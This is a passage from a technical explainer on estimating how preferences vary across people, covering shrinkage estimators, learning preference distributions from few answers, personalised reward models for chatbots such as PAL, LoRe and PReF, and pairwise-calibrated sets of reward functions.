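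A better prior wouldn't remove the problem. Even if the company knew that everyone was at either 0.8 or 0.2, its best possible estimates for each person would still have a variance of only 0.067. People who chose each style twice would all get an estimate of 0.5, even though nobody is at 0.5.

Thomas Louis proved in 1984 that the best individual estimates are too close together when the data and the prior are normal, and Malay Ghosh extended the result to other distributions in *Constrained Bayes Estimation With Applications* (1992). *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) states that the estimates vary less than we should expect the true values to vary, unless the data leave no uncertainty about how the true values differ from their average.

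Astronomers had the same problem by 1940, when Arthur Eddington complained that colleagues were using his correction for noisy measurements to study the spread of the true values (quoted in Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen, 2025, *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport*). He pointed out that the corrected values understated that spread by as much as the raw values overstated it. In the divided population, the standard deviation of the raw shares is 1.2 times the true one, and the true one is 1.2 times that of the shrunk estimates.

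The error can change a decision. Jaffe and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on whether promotional emails lead customers to visit a website. The shrunk estimates were positive for almost every group of customers, which suggests that the emails nearly always help. But when they estimated the distribution of effects directly, the effects seemed to form two clusters. The emails clearly worked in the larger cluster. The effects in the smaller one were centred on zero, and some were negative.

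One remedy is to stretch the shrunk estimates away from their average until their variance is right. *Bayesian Benchmarking with Applications to Small Area Estimation* (Datta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2009) derives an adjustment of this kind for official statistics such as state poverty rates. In the divided population, the company would multiply each estimate's distance from 0.5 by 1.2.

| Estimate | Variance | Average squared error | People with an estimate above 0.7 |
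|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.090 | 0 | 50% |
| Raw shares | 0.130 | 0.040 | 42% |
| Shrunk | 0.062 | 0.028 | 21% |
| Shrunk, then stretched | 0.090 | 0.030 | 42% |

Stretching adds little error here, and Jaffe and colleagues prove that the best way of matching the mean and variance at most doubles the smallest possible error. But the distribution of the stretched estimates still has the wrong shape, because they take five values when the population has only two. The company would do better to choose each person's style using the shrunk estimates and to estimate the distribution separately.

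### Learning the whole distribution from a few answers each

Frederic Lord studied this problem in the 1960s for psychological tests with only a few questions, where p is a person's chance of answering correctly. The data are the numbers of people who chose A (or answered correctly) zero times, once, twice and so on. As with repeated comparisons, with t answers per person we can learn only the first t moments of p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ.

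Tian and colleagues estimate these moments and then look for a distribution that matches them:

1. For each k up to t, find the share of all sets of k answers from each person in which every answer is A. The average over people estimates the kth moment.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into a fine grid.
3. Use a linear or quadratic programme to decide how many people to put at each grid point, so that the moments come as close as possible to the estimates.

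The error of an estimate is its earth mover's distance from the true distribution, the smallest average distance people would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone's true position is 0.5, an estimate that puts everyone at 0.45 has an error of 0.05, and one that puts half at 0 and half at 1 has an error of 0.5. Total variation distance would give both estimates the maximum possible error.

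Having few answers per person limits how accurate any method can be. As we saw earlier, with three answers per person, no method can distinguish an even spread of p from two equal camps at 21.1% and 78.9%. The distance between these populations is about 0.13, so any single estimate must be at least 0.064 from one of them. Tian and colleagues prove that with t answers per person, the worst-case expected error exceeds 1/(4t) for any method and any number of people. For three answers, this bound is 0.083.

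Other populations are easier to identify. Four answers each from an unlimited number of people would identify the divided population exactly, and the company wouldn't need to assume that there are two types. The first four moments determine the average of (p − 0.2)²(p − 0.8)², which is zero only if everyone is at 0.2 or 0.8.

The guarantee for the moment method is an error of at most

π/t + a term of order 3ᵗ × t × log t / √n

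where n is the number of people. The first part shrinks as people give more answers, in line with the lower limit. The second grows quickly with t, because small mistakes in the high moments can have a large effect on the estimated distribution. As a practical guide, the bound is far too cautious. With seven answers each, the first part is 0.45, and reducing the second to 0.05 with 95% confidence would take more than a trillion people. Putting everyone at 0.5 without asking any questions can never give an error above 0.5.

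Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, instead choose the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely. Unlike fitting a mixture with a fixed number of types, this is a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck at a poor solution. Several distributions may fit equally well, but the guarantee applies to all of them. The table gives the rates at which the errors shrink, without constant factors.

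| Method | Few answers each (t up to about log n) | More answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of raw shares | 1/√t | 1/√t |
| Matching moments | 1/t | Fails, because the high moments are too noisy |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/t | 1/√(t log n) |

The rate in the last cell holds for t up to roughly n^(2/9), and the raw histogram has a further error of order 1/√n. Vinayak and colleagues prove that no method can beat the maximum likelihood rates by more than a constant factor. When people give few answers, getting four times as many from each person would halve the raw histogram's error but cut the maximum likelihood error to about a quarter. Once there are enough people, adding more helps much less. In the region covered by the last column, going from 1,000 people to a million reduces the guaranteed error by only about 30%.

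Real data gave better results than the worst cases suggest. Tian and colleagues estimated how the chance of a late departure varied across 25,156 flights with at least 50 records each. Their estimates from only six or ten records per flight closely matched the distribution from the full records.

Tian and colleagues also asked whether the chance of a male puppy varies between dog litters, using data on about 8,000 litters. The first two moments were about 0.497 and 0.249, so the variance was only about 0.002, and they couldn't distinguish the distribution from one in which every litter has the same chance. A raw histogram would still have shown many litters with mostly males or mostly females. The data couldn't rule out small differences between litters. If a tenth of litters had chances outside the range from 45% to 55%, they say they would need a slightly larger dataset to detect this reliably.

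An accurate estimate of the distribution of p can still give a poor estimate of the average utility gap. Under the Bradley-Terry model, moving 1% of people from a p of 0.99 to 0.9999 changes the distribution by an earth mover's distance of only 0.0001, but it raises the average utility gap by 0.046. The method is therefore better for estimating how often people choose A than how much they would gain from it.

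### Hierarchical models of chatbot preferences

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected comparisons of 28 chatbots from 23,404 people in the US and UK. They used a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and gives each chatbot an overall score, plus adjustments for a person's age, ethnicity and politics. The model also estimates how large these adjustments tend to be.

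Rankings varied most by age. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots had nearly equal scores, so small differences in preference could move them several places. The statistical model also doesn't adjust for individuals, so the results don't show how much people of the same age disagree.

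*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies shrinkage to individuals. Its main data come from PRISM, in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a line for each of 1,394 people to convert the model's score into that person's rating. The line's offset reflects how high or low the person's ratings are in general, and its slope reflects how widely they spread their ratings. The method shrinks both towards the population average.

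| How the reward model's scores become ratings | Root-mean-square error on new ratings |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.1 |
| The same line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.7 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.3 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with using the same line for everyone, but separate lines without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0%. Shrinkage helped more when people had given few ratings. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the shared line, while shrunk lines were better than the shared line from five ratings on. With about three ratings per person, the shrunk lines were worse than the shared line, probably because that is too few to estimate how noisy a person's own line is.

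Most of the gain came from the offsets, which on their own reduced the error by 7.5%. An offset raises or lowers all of a person's ratings equally, so it doesn't affect which of two replies they prefer. The slopes didn't change the predicted choices either, so the method got 68.3% of them right, the same as the shared line. These results show that people use a rating scale differently, which is useful to know when combining ratings, but they don't measure how much people's preferences differ.

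The method also depends on normal distributions. Raj can forecast from a short pilot how much shrinkage will help, and on four datasets the forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain. On a fifth, where people chose from ordered categories, the forecast gain was 18% and the actual gain was 0.5%.

### What the wrong prior does to minorities

In the earlier example of a small type, 95% of people choose A with probability 0.8 and the other 5% choose it with probability 0.2. The mean of p is 0.77 and its variance is 0.017. With four answers per person, ω is only 0.30, so the company moves everybody's estimate most of the way to 0.77. Someone who rejects A all four times gets an estimate of 0.54, and the company would conclude that this person slightly prefers A.

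| Average squared error | Raw shares | Shrunk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.040 | 0.004 |
| Minority | 0.040 | 0.163 |
| Everyone | 0.040 | 0.012 |

Shrinkage here cuts the overall error, which is the usual measure, by 70%. But it quadruples the error for the minority, whose estimates average 0.60 instead of 0.20.

Part of the harm comes from the shape of the prior. The company would get the same estimates by assuming a beta distribution with this average and variance, which has a single peak and puts very few people near 0.2. If the company knew about the two groups, it would give someone who rejected A four times an estimate of 0.24. But someone who chose A once in four answers would still get 0.53, so even a correct prior helps only minority members whose answers are clear enough.

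The company can check its prior against the counts. If 10,000 people answer four times each, the beta distribution implies that about 107 will never choose A, but the actual number will be about 220. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company could conclude that its prior has too few people at the low end, even though it couldn't identify every member of the minority.

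In the PRISM data, shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. Raj warns that shrinkage most strongly affects people with the fewest ratings. If those people come mostly from underrepresented groups, more of the harm will fall on those groups, so Raj recommends checking the results for minority raters separately.

Shrinking each person's estimate towards the average of their demographic group helps only if group membership predicts preferences. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, education and politics. Only gender had a statistically significant link with people's offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Shrinking towards group averages would not help a minority whose members come from every demographic group.

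More answers per person would help such a minority. With eight answers each, ω rises to 0.46, and someone who rejects A every time gets an estimate of 0.42, so the company would at least predict that this person usually prefers B.

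## Shared structure that lets people learn from one another's data

Shrinkage improves an estimate of how one person would answer a question by using other people's answers to it. But a chatbot can write an unlimited number of replies, and someone who has compared four pairs has given the developer no direct information about the rest. To predict that person's other choices, the developer needs to know which tastes tend to go together. The developer can learn this from pooled answers if the data record who gave each answer.

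The usual approach uses everyone's data to learn what people have in common, and each person's own answers to estimate only a few numbers. Suppose 10,000 people compare replies described by 4,096 features. A separate linear model for each person would need about 41 million weights. Instead, a developer could learn eight shared prototypes, each with 4,096 weights, and describe each person as a blend of them. That takes 32,768 numbers for the prototypes and 80,000 for the people, or about 113,000 in total. Each person has eight unknowns instead of 4,096, so a few dozen answers might be enough to estimate them.

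A person can be 70% one prototype and 30% another, which a mixture of types doesn't allow. If a reply's value is 2 under the first prototype and −1 under the second, its value to this person is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1. The approach works only if nearly everyone's preferences are close to some blend of the prototypes.

### PAL

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, build reward models from prototypes in two ways. PAL-A extends the ideal point model. A neural network f places each reply, together with its prompt, on a map. Each person has an ideal point a, which is a blend of K prototype ideals:

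a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + ... + w_K p_K

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The chance that the person picks reply A over reply B rises with

‖f(B) − f(a)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(a)‖²

which is how much closer A is to their ideal, in squared distance. Everyone shares the network and the prototypes, and only the weights are personal. The network is there because distances between a language model's embeddings may not match people's own sense of which replies are similar.

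In PAL-A a person has the same ideal for every prompt. PAL-B lets it change, since someone may want a short answer to a factual question and a long one about a holiday. Each prototype is now a function g that turns a prompt into a direction, and the utility of a reply is

f(reply) · (w₁g₁(prompt) + ... + w_K g_K(prompt))

Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because PAL-A can take more work to tune.

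Training starts from random values. At each step, the developer draws a batch of comparisons from many people and predicts each choice by blending the prototypes according to the weights of the person who made it. The developer then adjusts the network, the prototypes and those people's weights together to reduce the errors. For a new person, the developer keeps the network and prototypes fixed and learns only that person's K weights. Until the person has answered a question, the developer can use the average weights of the people in the training data.

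The main test used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The simulated majority always preferred the longer summary and the minority the shorter one. PAL used two prototypes and ten answers from each new person. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

| Method | People in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one model for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, with a learned vector for each person | 91.0% | 55.3% |
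| PAL-B, small network on a frozen language model | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL-B, language model also trained | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL's 36-point lead on new people is less impressive than it looks. P-DPO, a personalised version of DPO, treats every new person as average, so it did not use the ten answers. The test also suits PAL unusually well, because there really are two groups and one answer is enough to show which group a person belongs to.

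On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between AI-generated images, PAL-B predicted 70.0% of choices correctly with 6.3 million trained parameters. PickScore, a pooled model with 986 million parameters, predicted 68.0%. Personalisation didn't produce this gain, since Chen and colleagues report that PAL could beat earlier models even with a single prototype. When different people judged the same pair of training images, they agreed 94% of the time, which leaves little to personalise. To create disagreement, the researchers added red and blue filters to the images and simulated two groups, one that liked each colour. PAL then predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, against 75.4% for a pooled model.

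### Learning a shared sense of distance

PAL-A has to learn people's ideal points and their measure of distance at the same time. Xu and Davenport (2020) studied this problem for a single person in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) worked out how much easier the problem becomes when many people share one measure of distance.

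With two features, such as length and warmth, the squared distance between two replies is

a × (length gap)² + 2b × (length gap) × (warmth gap) + c × (warmth gap)²

The numbers a and c measure how much each feature matters, and b measures how the two features interact. With d features there are d(d + 1)/2 such numbers, which form a matrix M.

Suppose for now that people can report exactly how much closer one reply is to their ideal than another. For replies x and y and a person with ideal u, that difference is

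(xᵀMx − yᵀMy) + (x − y) · v, where v = −2Mu

Each answer is then one linear equation in the unknowns M and v. For K people there are d(d + 1)/2 + dK unknowns, so each person has to answer at least

d + d(d + 1)/(2K)

questions on average. With ten features, someone on their own would have to answer 65, but 55 people would need only 11 each. Canal and colleagues construct sets of questions that reach this minimum. With ordinary choices, which are noisy and don't reveal the size of the difference, they prove that order d + d²/K answers per person are enough for accurate predictions, ignoring logarithmic factors. If only r directions in the feature space matter to anyone, order r answers each are enough, given enough people.

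They tried this on the same 48 people and 37 colours that Tatli and colleagues used. Each colour had three features, scaled so that equal distances look equally different. A learned measure of distance predicted preferences much better than the original scale did, and it depended mostly on lightness. A shared measure was slightly better than separate ones when each person had answered fewer than 20 questions. With more answers, separate measures did better, so these people didn't judge distance in exactly the same way.

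Sharing the measure of distance doesn't reduce the number of answers needed to find each person's own ideal. With 4,096 features and 10,000 people, the formula gives 4,935 questions per person, of which 4,096 are for finding the ideal.

### Why fewer answers can reveal nothing about distance

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that a developer generally can't learn the shared measure of distance if each person answers d or fewer questions, even without trying to find anyone's ideal. Every possible measure fits the answers perfectly, even with infinitely many people who report exact differences.

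This is because each person adds d unknowns, the entries of v. Suppose we pick the wrong matrix M. Each of a person's answers then puts one condition on v. If there are at most d answers and the differences x − y point in independent directions, we can always find a v that satisfies them all. We can therefore make the wrong M fit everyone's answers by moving their ideals. For example, someone who picks a short, neutral reply over a long, warm one might care mainly about length and like short replies, or care mainly about tone and like neutral ones.

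The independence condition holds for almost any set of items whose features vary freely, but it fails if many of the items lie in low-dimensional subspaces. Products in one category, for instance, may differ in only a few ways. Wang and colleagues use this in a divide-and-conquer method:

1. Take the items in one r-dimensional subspace, and ask many people at least r + 1 questions each about them. Even if a person's ideal is outside the subspace, some point inside it would produce the same answers. The problem therefore has only r dimensions, and the method of Canal and colleagues can find the measure of distance within the subspace.
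2. Repeat this for other subspaces, with different people if necessary.
3. Find the full matrix M that agrees best with all these partial measures, and adjust it if it implies any negative squared distances.

With two features, three sets of replies are enough to recover the whole matrix, even if nobody answers questions about more than one set. Suppose the replies in the first set differ only in length, and people's answers show that one unit of length adds a = 1 to the squared distance. The replies in the second set differ only in warmth, and one unit of warmth adds c = 4. In the third set, length and warmth rise together, and one unit of both adds 6. This total equals a + 2b + c, where b is the off-diagonal entry of the matrix, so b is 0.5.

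In simulations with ten features and 80 one-dimensional subspaces, two ordinary choices per person were enough for good estimates. The method also worked when the items were near the subspaces rather than exactly on them, but it got worse the further away they were. It also needs the right model of noise, because it has to infer the scale of distance from how inconsistent people are. Along a single line, people who always choose the closer item give the same answers at any scale.

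The number of subspaces needed is a bigger obstacle for chatbots. Each r-dimensional subspace supplies r(r + 1)/2 of the numbers in M, so learning M with 4,096 features would require at least 8.4 million one-dimensional subspaces, or 233,000 eight-dimensional ones. The method is more realistic for a few dozen features.

PAL avoids the negative result by restricting people's ideals instead of the items. If every ideal is a blend of K prototypes, each person adds only about K unknowns. For a version of PAL-A with a linear network, Chen and colleagues prove that order K answers per person are enough if the training data includes at least order d² people. With d = 4,096 features, that is about 17 million people. With 10,000 people, their bound on the error for newcomers is above 40, though the error can't exceed 1. The theorem explains why prototypes help, but only experiments can show whether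 they work at realistic sizes.

### Low-rank reward models

Three groups proposed nearly the same simpler model at about the same time. It has no distances, only a set of base functions φ that score replies, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of those scores:

utility = w₁φ₁(reply) + ... + w_B φ_B(reply)

This model is called "low-rank" because a table of every person's utility for every reply would have rank at most B. For a new person, the base functions stay fixed, and fitting the person's B weights is an ordinary logistic regression. This fit can't get stuck at a poor solution, although learning the base functions can.

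*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, and shows that PAL-B is a special case of its model. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allow any weights.

The data don't determine the base functions uniquely. A developer could replace a function for length and one for warmth with their sum and their difference, change everyone's weights to match, and predict the same choices. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this freedom made training unstable, so they added a penalty on large weights. The same freedom is also a reason not to treat each base function as a separate human value.

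Training has to use information about who gave each answer. Barreto and colleagues simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They tested the models on 500 new people, with ten answers from each. Their model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. They also refitted the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each new person, but this did no better than the unmodified pooled model. A model trained to predict the average answer apparently doesn't learn the features that people disagree about.

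They also analyse how to divide a training budget between m raters who give n answers each. With many raters, the gap between a model's average error on the training data and its error in the whole population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most about

√(2 log(2/δ) × (V₁/n + V₂)/m)

V₁ is how much the error varies between one person's answers, and V₂ is how much the average error varies between people. Collecting more answers from the same raters reduces only the V₁ term, so some error remains however many they give. For a fixed number of answers, the bound is smallest when every answer comes from a different rater. But the bound takes the model as given and doesn't account for learning each rater's weights, which requires several answers from that rater.

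### Accuracy and the number of answers

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with PAL and with VPL, which uses a neural network to turn a person's answers into a vector that describes the person. The table shows accuracy for people who weren't in the training data.

| Data | Answers from each new person | Pooled model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 3.9 on average | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
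| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated people | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, real raters | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |

The gain over the pooled model was largest where people had given the fewest answers. This is surprising if the gain comes from personal weights, because four choices between two replies give at most four bits of information about a person. The gain may have been smaller for the Reddit raters partly because they followed the same strict instructions and had less to disagree about. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the ten-point gain on PRISM comes from personal weights rather than other differences in training.

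*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a better test. It predicts each person's choices with their own weights and then with those of another person chosen at random. If the other person's weights predict the choices just as well, the model hasn't learned anything about the individual.

Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of answers. They had a language model play 84 users, each with two preferences, such as for formal or concise replies. The next table shows how often a simulated user preferred the personalised reply to an ordinary one.

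| Method | After 5 answers | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

Their method, PReF, also chooses which questions to ask. Each time, it picks the pair of replies whose predicted outcome is most uncertain given the person's earlier answers. With 15 questions chosen this way, it did as well as with more than 40 chosen at random. When each person gave 40 answers, using more than six base functions brought little improvement. Extra functions can describe people in more detail, but they also add weights to estimate.

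PAL did very well in its own developers' tests but poorly in the other two groups' tests, where each group's own method outperformed it. So the rankings may depend on the data and on how well each group tuned its rivals' methods. All of these tests show that about 10 to 50 answers can be enough to improve on a pooled model when people's preferences differ.

The best evidence from real people comes from a small study of 28 volunteers. Shenfeld and colleagues learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices, using base functions trained on simulated users. In 15 more choices, the volunteers preferred the personalised reply to GPT-4o's ordinary reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

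A general-purpose language model could also read a person's past choices and guess the next one. When Barreto and colleagues tried this with ten choices per person, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance. Those models date from 2024, and the simulated tastes, such as a dislike of adverbs, were unusual. On *Personalized RewardBench*, a test from April 2026, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in all three subject areas.

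Methods with personal weights need comparisons from the new person, which many datasets lack. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could test them on only one of its three families of data, because in the others every prompt came from a different user who had never compared replies. *PerSPL* (2026) tries to get more out of a few comparisons by also training on replies that nobody has judged. That requires scores comparable across prompts, which comparisons of replies to the same prompt can't provide.

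### People the shared structure doesn't fit

Suppose the two prototypes in a PAL-A model have ideal reply lengths of 100 and 400 words, and a new person's ideal is 600. Non-negative weights that add up to 1 can only produce ideals between 100 and 400, so the model will estimate this person's ideal as 400. It will correctly predict that they prefer a 400-word reply to a 100-word one, but wrongly predict that they prefer 400 words to 700, which is closer to their ideal. More answers from this person won't help, because 400 is already the closest ideal the model can produce. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding prototypes as new people arrive.

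Unrestricted weights would solve this problem, since 600 is 1.67 × 400 − 0.67 × 100. But they can't represent a taste that none of the base functions measures. Suppose someone gives detail a weight of 1 and humour a weight of 2, but the base functions cover only detail. If differences in detail and humour are independent and follow the same bell curve, the model will predict about 65% of this person's choices, even if they never make a mistake. For someone who cares only about humour, it will do no better than chance.

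Training tends to leave out tastes that few people have. Suppose 1% of people give humour a weight of 2 and everyone else gives it 0, while everyone gives formality a weight of either 0.3 or −0.3. The average squared weight is 0.04 for humour and 0.09 for formality. If the model can add only one more base function, a least-squares fit will represent formality, even though the people who care about humour weight it nearly seven times as heavily as anyone weights formality.

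Average accuracy can easily hide this. If a model predicts 90% of choices for 95% of people and 50% for the rest, its average is 88%.

Most of the tests above can't detect the problem, because their simulated people fit the model by design. In PersonalLLM, everyone is a blend of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, just as LoRe assumes. When Bose and colleagues made these people more diverse, LoRe's accuracy for newcomers fell only from 96.1% to 93.3%, while the pooled model's fell from 93.1% to 86.4%. This shows that LoRe remains accurate when the blends vary more, but the test included no one whose preferences fell outside the possible blends.

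Barreto and colleagues come closer to testing people who don't fit the shared structure. They used reward models as raters, eight for one dataset and ten for another, and kept only comparisons on which at least three raters disagreed with the majority. They left out one rater at a time, learned the features from the rest, and then adapted to the missing rater using 50 of its choices. In most cases, their method matched or clearly beat a pooled model. But each reward model was itself trained on many people's pooled answers, which smooths out unusual tastes, so a real person could differ from the others much more than these models do.

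A developer could look for badly served people by checking the model's accuracy for each person separately, but this is unreliable when each person has answered few questions. A model that predicts someone's choices 70% of the time has a 35% chance of getting two or more of four test questions wrong. It is easier to estimate how much accuracy varies across the population, which takes only two test questions per person, just as two answers per person are enough to estimate the variance of preferences. In the example with an average accuracy of 88%, the model would get both of two randomly chosen test questions wrong for 2.2% of people, compared with 1.4% if its accuracy were 88% for everyone. Among 10,000 people, that is about 220 compared with 144, a difference far too large to be chance, although the developer still wouldn't know which people are badly served.

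## From disagreement to several reward functions

To use methods with personal weights, a developer needs to know which answers came from the same person. Anonymous answers show only what share of people prefer one reply to another, and many different populations could have produced the same shares. A developer can still match those shares without recovering the real population. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward function with a small set of weighted ones. They look for any set that, counted by weight, splits over each pair of replies in the same proportions as people do, and they propose training a separate chatbot on each function.

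### Pairwise calibration

Suppose a set has three reward functions with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the functions weighted 50% and 20% score reply A above reply B. The set's share for A is then 70%. If 64% of people prefer A, the set is wrong by 6 percentage points on this pair. A set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (set's share − people's share)² ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of replies from the starting chatbot. The definition assumes that each person would always give the same answer to the same question, so any inconsistency in people's answers counts as disagreement between them.

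A fairly small set of reward functions is enough. One way to build a set is to draw k people at random and weight their reward functions equally. If a share p of the population prefers A, the share among those k people has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, as in an opinion poll. This variance is never more than 1/(4k), so at least one group of k people has an average squared error that low. Therefore, 25 functions are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points, and 100 are enough for 5 points, however many people or replies there are.

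This proves that a good set exists but doesn't show how to find one, because nobody has answered enough questions to reveal their own reward function. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even with one prompt and exact shares for every pair. With m replies, some set of at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions fits perfectly (46 for ten replies), but unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find such a set in time polynomial in the number of replies. Approximate methods may still work well.

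The developer also has only a sample of answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, but only one person judges the pair, so the recorded share is 0 or 100%. A set of reward functions that predicts a share of 60% then has an expected squared error of 0.24, and a set that predicts 50% has 0.25. The difference of 0.01 is the second set's squared error against the true share. Sampling noise adds the same amount to every set's expected error, so the best set still has the lowest expected error, and one judgement per pair is enough to compare sets. The developer needs at least two people to judge the same pair to find out how much of the 0.24 is noise.

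Halpern and colleagues bound how much the measured error can differ from its expected value in a finite sample. For eight linear reward functions with 4,096 features each, keeping the difference below 0.1 would take about 12 billion comparisons. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of functions and features.

A calibrated set could also contain a function that most people would find objectionable. Another theorem lets the developer remove functions that disagree with people more than β times as often as the best possible function does, plus a margin. These outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight. But if the average majority is 76%, even the best function disagrees with a randomly chosen person 24% of the time. Disagreement can't exceed 100%, so the theorem can exclude functions only if β is below about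 4, and the outliers could then hold almost a third of the weight or more.

### Training on the remaining disagreement

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the set of reward functions one at a time. They train the first function on the shares of votes instead of the majority's answer. For each pair, they then subtract the set's current share from the people's share and train the next function on the difference. They refit all the weights after each step.

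For example, if 60% of people prefer A and the first function favours A, the set's share for A is 100% and the difference is 60 − 100 = −40 points. This negative difference pushes the next function towards B, and weighting the two functions at 60% and 40% then matches the votes exactly.

They tested this on four datasets, using sets of up to eight reward functions fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B. They compared each set with the lowest error any single function could achieve, which comes from always favouring the majority's choice. Sets of two to four functions had lower error than this on every dataset, and the gains tapered off at around six functions.

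The benchmark is easy to beat when people disagree a lot. A reward function and its opposite, weighted equally, would give every reply a share of 50% without learning anything about people. This pair's average squared error is lower than the benchmark's whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it was on MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). The results on PersonalLLM (76%) and Reddit summaries (84%) are better evidence, although the "raters" in PersonalLLM were ten reward models. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would be a harder benchmark, because its predicted win rates can match a 63% majority with only one reward function.

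The functions in each set also ranked replies differently, though less so on the Reddit data. For a prompt about whether the Bible is based on facts, the five functions that Halpern and colleagues compared all put cautious answers first, and those answers differed mainly in tone and emphasis. The functions are therefore distinct, but this doesn't show that any of them resembles a real person's preferences.

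### The same disagreements, but different coalitions

Suppose 60% of people prefer short replies to detailed ones, and 60% prefer a warm tone to a neutral one. The table gives the weights in two sets of reward functions that match these percentages exactly.

| Style the function favours | Two camps | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Short, warm | 60% | 20% |
| Short, neutral | 0% | 40% |
| Detailed, warm | 0% | 40% |
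| Detailed, neutral | 40% | 0% |

Everyone who wants short replies also wants warm ones when there are two groups, but only a third of them do when there are three. Pairwise calibration preserves the size of each disagreement but doesn't preserve who agrees with whom.

Comparing the other combinations wouldn't help. Both populations split identically on all six comparisons among the four styles if people care equally about length and tone and choose at random between styles they like equally. This is because the choices of people with exactly opposite preferences cancel out, as in earlier examples.

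Training on the remaining disagreement would probably produce the two camps. If the first function favours short, warm replies, the difference is −40 points on both questions, so the next function learns to favour detailed, neutral ones. Weights of 60% and 40% then fit perfectly, so a third function has nothing left to learn. The method can therefore combine unrelated minorities into a camp that doesn't exist.

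*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six chatbots. In the first population, 60% of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in the reverse order. The second population has ten equally common rankings, in which a is the favourite of 50% of people, b of 30% and c of 20%. In both populations, the chatbot with the earlier letter wins each of the 15 pairwise comparisons 60% of the time, so the top three are a, b and c. These three include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of people like least.

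This ambiguity affects all three uses that Halpern and colleagues suggest for a calibrated set. A developer could show users replies from all the chatbots (or a summary of them), let each user pick a chatbot, or choose one at random according to the weights. In the six-chatbot example, choosing at random from one calibrated set would give users chatbot a 60% of the time and chatbot f 40%. With another set that is just as well calibrated, users would never get f. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't settle such questions, which would require rankings or choices from larger sets.

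### Choosing replies in proportion to their supporters

Kim and colleagues want each option's probability to reflect the share of people whose favourite it is. To find out which shares are possible, they group people by their favourite option. Everyone in a group prefers that option to every other, and the groups' win rates, weighted by group size, must add up to the observed win rates. Each group's win rates must also come from some mixture of rankings, which is hard to check. They drop this requirement, which leaves the limits described earlier, that the share of people whose favourite is a given option can't exceed that option's lowest win rate.

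In their three-option example, these limits describe the possible shares exactly, because some set of rankings can produce each extreme case: one-third for each option; two-thirds for A and one-third for B; or two-thirds for A and one-third for C. With more options, the limits may allow shares that no set of rankings could produce.

Kim and colleagues prove that picking each option with probability proportional to its limit satisfies four axioms:

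- **Monotonicity:** if some people move an option up their rankings and change nothing else, its probability doesn't fall.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one option to another, its probability is at least as high.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each option's probability is at least some positive fraction of its share of fans.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** the smaller a group is, the lower the limit on the probability it can win for its favourite by misreporting its other preferences.

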